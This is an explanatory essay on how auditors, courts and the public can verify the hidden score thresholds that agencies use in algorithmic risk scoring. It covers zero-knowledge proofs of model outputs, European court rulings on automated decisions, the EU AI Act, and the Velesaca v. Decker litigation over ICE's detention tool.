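Modern proof systems put the whole proof in one short file that anyone can check later. Some need secret random numbers during setup. Anyone who keeps a copy of those numbers can forge proofs, so an agency under audit shouldn't generate the numbers alone.

### One visit and one change of threshold

Suppose officers from the invented agency visit a man on 12 March because he scored 73. The public register contains commitments to the model and the threshold in force that day. When the system scored him, it added two more commitments to the register, one to his file and one to its recommendation, under a reference number instead of his name. After the visit, the agency sends him that number and a proof that his score reached the committed threshold. His lawyer can check the proof without learning that his score was 73 or that the threshold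 was 70.

The proof would be valid even though the agency tells the public that it acts at 80. Testing that claim requires the agency to prove also that the sealed threshold is 80, which reveals nothing it hasn't already announced. The agency can't prove this if it sealed 70, and if it sealed 80, it can't produce the original proof for a man who scored 73.

When an agency doesn't announce its threshold, the proofs show only that it applied the same sealed number to everyone. A judge or inspector still has to open the commitment to learn the number. In covert surveillance, the proofs would also have to go to the judge or inspector, because sending one to the suspect would reveal the operation.

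The agency also has to prove that the people it left alone scored below the threshold. Otherwise, it could secretly exempt someone who scored 91 because they are a friend of the chief. The threshold won't stay secret if people learn their scores in some other way. If it is a whole number and strictly applied, a person with a 69 who was left alone and a person with a 70 who wasn't can work it out by comparing scores.

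Suppose the agency has sealed a threshold of 80 and lawfully lowers it to 70 from 1 July. Before that date it publishes a new commitment with a new version number and start time, and the old one stays on the register. A proof about any decision has to use the commitment in force when the decision was made. Outsiders can see that the agency replaced the threshold file, but not whether the number went up or down. The agency could also prove that the change was no more than ten points, or that the right official had signed it. If it lowered the threshold for only a weekend, the register would show one new commitment on Friday and another on Monday.

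All of this depends on nobody being able to back-date an entry. If the agency could, it might visit someone who scored 73 in June and later claim that the lower threshold was already in force. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system that lets the public verify that secret government records follow secret rules. It combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite, to prevent back-dating.

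### How large a model an agency could prove

The time needed to prove a score depends mainly on the size of the model. A points scale takes a few dozen additions and comparisons, so proving one score should be quick on an ordinary computer. Proofs for large neural networks take much longer. The table uses timings from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The last column multiplies them by 100,000, the number of people the invented agency scores each month.

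| Model | Proof system | Time for one proof | One machine, 100,000 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | zkCNN | 88.3 seconds | 102 days |
| VGG-16 | zkPyTorch | 2.2 seconds | 2.5 days |
| Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters | zkLLM | 388.3 seconds | 449 days |
| A language model with 13 billion parameters | zkLLM | Under 15 minutes | Up to 1,042 days |

(The projects didn't all use the same hardware, so the comparison is rough.) Checking a proof is much faster than generating one. For Llama-2-7B, the proof is 183 kilobytes and takes 2.36 seconds to verify.

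Assuming a suitable machine costs $2 an hour, proving every Llama-2-7B score would cost about $21,600 a month. Proving only the 1,089 that led to action would cost about $235, but nobody could check the scores of the people the agency left alone. As a compromise, the agency could commit to all 100,000 results and prove a random sample that an auditor chooses afterwards. Proving a sample of 299 would take about 32 hours on one machine, but a sample that small could miss a rule that affects few people.

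Proofs are already practical for the points scales and modest statistical models that many agencies use. They are also possible for a small language model, but take a lot of computation. The largest commercial models are far bigger than any in the table.

Proof systems are still getting faster. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) handles many kinds of model and produces proofs up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model's calculation layer by layer. The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI* is faster still, with verification taking about 12 milliseconds, but it relies on observed properties of neural networks instead of the usual cryptographic assumptions. Its proofs also contain some of the model's weights and internal values, which makes it a poor choice for an agency that wants to keep the model secret.

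Most proof systems work with whole numbers, so the agency has to round a neural network's parameters before proving anything about it. The rounded model might give 70 to someone whom the original gave 69.9. The agency therefore has to use the rounded model for its live decisions too, or its proofs will be about a model it doesn't use.

Agencies could also prove more than individual scores. *VeriLoRA* (2025) distinguishes proofs about a model's individual outputs from proofs about its training or measured performance. With a performance proof, the hypothetical agency could show that 8.3% of its flags on a given test set were correct at the sealed threshold, without publishing the threshold.

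A training proof could show that nobody had added a secret exception to the model by hand, because the altered model would not match the output of the declared training procedure. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such proofs for XGBoost, a popular method for building tree ensembles. Its proving time is proportional to the number of trees, and 50 to 100 trees were enough for high accuracy in its tests. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) works on training proofs for language models.

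### False files, bad thresholds and unlogged visits

A proof takes the contents of the sealed file as given. If an officer invents a gang affiliation to raise someone from 69 to 70, the agency can still prove that the model gave that file a 70. Courts and prisons could sign the records they supply, and the proof could include a check of the signatures. This would stop the agency from inventing a conviction. But a signature shows only where a record came from, so an officer's intelligence report could have a valid signature and still be wrong.

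Under a quota rule, the agency also has to prove its ranking of the whole population, and everyone in that population has to be real. Kroll and colleagues discuss a similar weakness in the US visa lottery, where the operator could insert fictitious applicants. An agency with 1,000 places on its list could protect the 50 people at the bottom by adding 50 invented people at the top.

A valid proof also doesn't make the threshold a good one. The invented agency could prove that all its actions followed a sealed threshold of 70, even if most of them were against harmless people. Kroll and colleagues state that their method establishes consistency but doesn't make a policy sound. Kim (2017) adds in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to their article, that technical tools can't guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code.

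The method doesn't work retroactively. If an agency published no commitment in March, it can't use the method in October to prove which threshold it had fixed in March, so an auditor has to go back to logs and witnesses.

Even a system designed this way from the start covers only the decisions logged in it. If the agency seals a threshold of 80 and officers visit people who scored in the 70s without logging the visits, every published proof will still be valid. Auditors will find those visits only by comparing the log with independent records of what officers did.

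## Legal powers to obtain the threshold

Most of the records an audit needs belong to the agency, and an agency with a hidden threshold has little reason to hand them over. The table shows what different people can usually force it to disclose in Europe or the United States, though national laws vary.

| Who asks | Score | Threshold | Logs | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored person | Often, though police can refuse | Seldom as a number | Entries about themselves at most | An explanation, not the code |
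| Court | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if relevant to the case |
| European data protection regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US inspector general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a subpoena if a vendor holds it |
| Journalist or campaign group using records laws | Without names | Sometimes, often after a lawsuit | Extracts or totals | Seldom |

Journalists can ask for the threshold without having a score or suspecting wrongdoing, but they face the most exemptions, including those for classified information and investigative methods. A request also covers only existing records. If officers act on scores of 70 or above out of habit, and nobody has written this down, the agency can truthfully reply that it has no record of a threshold.

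Inspectors general work inside government and don't face those exemptions. Chicago's inspector general was able to report how many people the police had scored and how long the scores had gone without an update. Federal inspectors general can demand their own agency's records and subpoena a contractor's, but they can only recommend changes. The heads of the justice, defence and homeland security departments can halt some audits on national security grounds, but Congress must be told.

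Data protection regulators in the EU can obtain any information they need for their work without waiting for a complaint. But they are short of staff, and in many countries a different body oversees the intelligence services.

A court can order the disclosure of almost anything relevant, but only if somebody brings a case, and people who don't know they have a score seldom do. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes American drivers whom officers stopped because software had flagged their movements or finances. The real reason came out only through the drivers' own inquiries and court proceedings. In an Oregon case, an immigration officer testified that a raid followed a lead from ELITE, software that gives a confidence score to the addresses of possible deportation targets. He didn't know what data the lead came from. A judge who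 wanted to know the cutoff would have to question whoever runs such software, because the officers who use it may not know what the cutoff is.

### When a score counts as a decision

People with scores have the strongest interest in the threshold. In Europe, two cases about credit scores established much of what they can demand.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about a woman known in court as OQ, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

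That last point mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a score is itself such a decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

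An agency in SCHUFA's position may produce the score only if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. It must also give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The ruling depends on how lenders behave. The German court had found that too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases, and an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of this finding. The CJEU didn't say what percentage would be enough. An agency that acted on 40% of people just above a cutoff and 20% of those just below could argue that its score wasn't decisive. To rebut this, a claimant might need the same records they are trying to obtain, so it helps that a regulator or judge can ask for them first.

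### What the agency has to explain

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with the content of the explanation. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her, including a score, showed very good credit standing.

An expert appointed by a Vienna court listed what CK would need to check the result: her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this information, CK could have tested whether the company had treated her consistently.

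The CJEU didn't adopt the list. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form she could understand. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

An explanation of that kind can put bounds on a cutoff without revealing it. Suppose the invented agency tells a man who scored 73 that, without a weapons arrest, he would have scored 65 and officers would have left him alone. The cutoff must then be between 66 and 73, which contradicts the agency's public claim of 80.

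The CJEU's ruling requires a company to explain the calculation it actually used. The court said that if the score CK received differed from the assessment behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that the details were trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must show the protected information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. The Austrian judgment that CK was trying to enforce dated from October 2019, more than five years before the ruling.

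### Screening air passengers

*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerns the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, under which a special unit in each country screens air passengers for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. Software compares bookings with databases of wanted people or with criteria set in advance, and a person has to review each match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority.

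The CJEU held that criteria set in advance cannot come from a self-learning system that can change them, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger, which would undermine the human review and the passenger's right to go to court.

Commentators disagree about how far this restricts machine learning. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reads the passage as an attempt to limit self-learning algorithms, while another article on Verfassungsblog (2023) calls it ambiguous and suggests it may permit machine learning under very strict conditions. A model that people train, check and then freeze might be allowed, although the objection about opacity would remain. The CJEU's discussion of self-learning doesn't mention cutoffs, but a cutoff that software adjusted by itself would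 seem to have the same defect as a self-adjusting weight. A quota rule is harder to judge, because a person chooses the number of places and the software then moves the cutoff.

The ruling also says who may see the screening rules:

- Passengers don't have to see the criteria while the authority is still handling their case, but they must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue.
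- If they sue, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. Passengers must be able to do the same, except where state security is under threat.
- The screening unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national regulator may investigate them.

The unit must document all this processing, including the human reviews. An auditor with those records could compare what the software flagged with what the reviewers forwarded.

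### Which of these rulings bind the police

When police process personal data to prevent or investigate crime, the Law Enforcement Directive (2016) applies instead of the GDPR. The directive has a similar rule against solely automated decisions, but its right of access doesn't include the "logic involved". The two credit rulings therefore apply to police scores only by analogy. They can apply directly to a welfare office, and usually to an immigration authority when it isn't investigating crime.

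The air passenger ruling binds the units and police forces that use passenger data, but it too applies only by analogy to a list of likely burglars. The CJEU held that EU countries may use the data only for the directive's purposes of fighting terrorism and serious crime, so intelligence services may not use it for general monitoring.

Police may tell a person very little when disclosure would harm an investigation or state security, but the person can then ask the regulator to check the file. Agence Europe reports a CJEU judgment that if the regulator's reply also gives only the bare minimum, a court must be able to see the regulator's reasons, evidence and conclusions, and weigh the need for secrecy against the person's rights. A judge can therefore see the threshold even if the person is never told it.

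British courts may take account of these rulings but aren't bound by them, so John Pegram's challenge to Avon and Somerset Police will depend on British law.

### The EU's AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) sets rules that apply before anyone complains about a system. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A record of actions could help show whether an agency's use of a system is banned. If officers visited everyone above a cutoff and nobody below it, that would be some evidence that they relied on the score alone.

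Many other systems for assessing the risk that someone will offend, or poses a security risk at a border, count as high-risk. These systems must log events automatically, and the people overseeing them must be able to understand their limits and override the systems. The agency must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. That is short for an audit of persistent scores, since the agency could delete the log of a March decision by October. The Act also doesn't explicitly require every log to include the threshold.

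These duties were supposed to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Until then, an auditor who finds no usable log at a European police force can't cite a breach of the AI Act's logging rules, though other laws may require records.

The Act doesn't apply to systems that a country uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could use a system like Lavender without keeping the logs the Act otherwise requires. If police also used the system against ordinary crime, the Act would cover that use.

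The Act also leaves a gap for handwritten rules. It defines AI by its ability to infer outputs from what it receives, and according to its preamble, the definition shouldn't cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. ICE's detention tool, which uses editable tables of points, would probably fall outside this definition, while a machine-learning model with the same cutoff would meet it. It is less clear whether the definition covers a points scale that was fitted statistically.

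### *Velesaca v. Decker*

In the United States, a dispute over ICE's detention tool shows that outsiders can obtain a lot of data about such a tool, though obtaining it may change little. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested data on custody decisions under the Freedom of Information Act and had to sue to get it. In June 2017, ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend release. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022), ICE's New York office released about 47% of people it rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, and 4% between then and September 2019. (NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al* gives the second figure as 3%.)

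NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, filed a class action in February 2020. According to a summary of the court's May 2020 opinion by Midpage, a legal research site, Hausman's analysis of ICE's data showed that the release rate, including releases on bond, had fallen from 30–40% in 2013 and 2014 to 1–2% in 2018 and 2019. A senior ICE official declared that officers still reviewed each case individually, and ICE argued that the figures reflected the mix of cases and supervisors' discretion.

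A different mix of cases could explain some of the fall, but it is hard to see how it could explain the figures for people ICE itself considered low-risk. The 2017 version of the tool also made it harder to get a low rating, so those who still got one should have been especially safe to release.

The judge found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove a "no-release policy", and issued a preliminary injunction that barred the New York office from using stricter practices than those in place before 6 June 2017. ICE had objected that there was no written decision to review, but the judge replied that a final policy could be inferred from the agency's conduct and its effects. That reasoning would help anyone whose only evidence of a hidden threshold is a pattern of actions, although it comes from a preliminary ruling by one trial court.

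The plaintiffs soon asked the court to enforce the injunction, and the parties settled in March 2022. ICE agreed to consider release in every case, document each assessment, train its officers and send regular reports to the plaintiffs' lawyers. The reports let outsiders follow the decisions over time, which a single records request doesn't allow.

In March 2025 the lawyers told the court that ICE had breached the settlement. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, they said that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. Later that year Judge Alvin Hellerstein agreed that ICE wasn't complying. Newsday gives the figures from his order:

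| Period | Released | Bond set |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | About 16% | About 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | Under 2% | 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Most of the last period fell under the Biden administration, so a practice that began under Trump had continued after an injunction, a settlement and a change of president.

According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, a federal judge ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. He also extended the three-year monitoring period by a day for every day that ICE fails to comply.

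The settlement covers people whom ICE may choose to release, and another dispute could shrink that group. Law & Crime reports that in July 2025 ICE told its agents to deny bond to anyone who had entered the country without inspection. If courts accepted that policy, many people would no longer be eligible for the individual decision that the settlement guarantees. The federal appeals court covering New York rejected the policy in April 2026, but two other appeals courts had sided with the government. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Immigration Detention Lawsuit Ends in Major Court Defeat* says the Supreme Court is likely to resolve the conflict.

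### Federal rules on high-impact AI

The White House budget office set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

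An impact assessment could be a good place to look for a cutoff, but the memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish one. It doesn't apply to state or local police, or to national security systems. Like the EU's AI Act, it also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so ICE could argue that its detention tool isn't covered.

### Letting auditors see what the public can't

Security agencies have reasons for secrecy beyond the risk that people will stay just under a published cutoff. A sudden drop in the cutoff from 80 to 70 could reveal that police had received a warning of an attack. If a group knew that the police could follow only 160 people, it could try to overload them with decoys. Explaining a score might also expose an informant or an intercepted phone.

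These are good reasons not to publish the threshold immediately, but they don't justify hiding it from an auditor with a security clearance. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors already examine secret surveillance records and publish reports without the sensitive details. A cleared auditor of the invented agency could likewise report that the agency's actual cutoff was lower than its stated one, without giving either number. The arrangement is weaker if the agency decides who gets a clearance or which records the auditor sees.

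Closed hearings let the parties argue about a secret threshold before a judge. In trade-secret cases, EU law allows courts to restrict who attends and to publish a redacted judgment, but at least one person from each side and their lawyers must have access. In state security cases, the scored person can be excluded altogether. Britain then uses special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers that represent the person's interests but generally can't discuss the case with them after seeing the secret evidence. A special advocate could discover that the agency used a threshold of 70 instead of 80, but might never learn that the person's score of 73 was based on someone else's arrest.

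Delayed publication works better for thresholds than for informants' names, because an old cutoff soon loses much of its value to anyone trying to evade it. The agency could publish each cutoff a year after replacing it, with a time limit on secrecy so that it couldn't withhold a cutoff forever by never changing it. But if the agency deletes its logs after six months, nobody will be able to check the published cutoff against what officers did.
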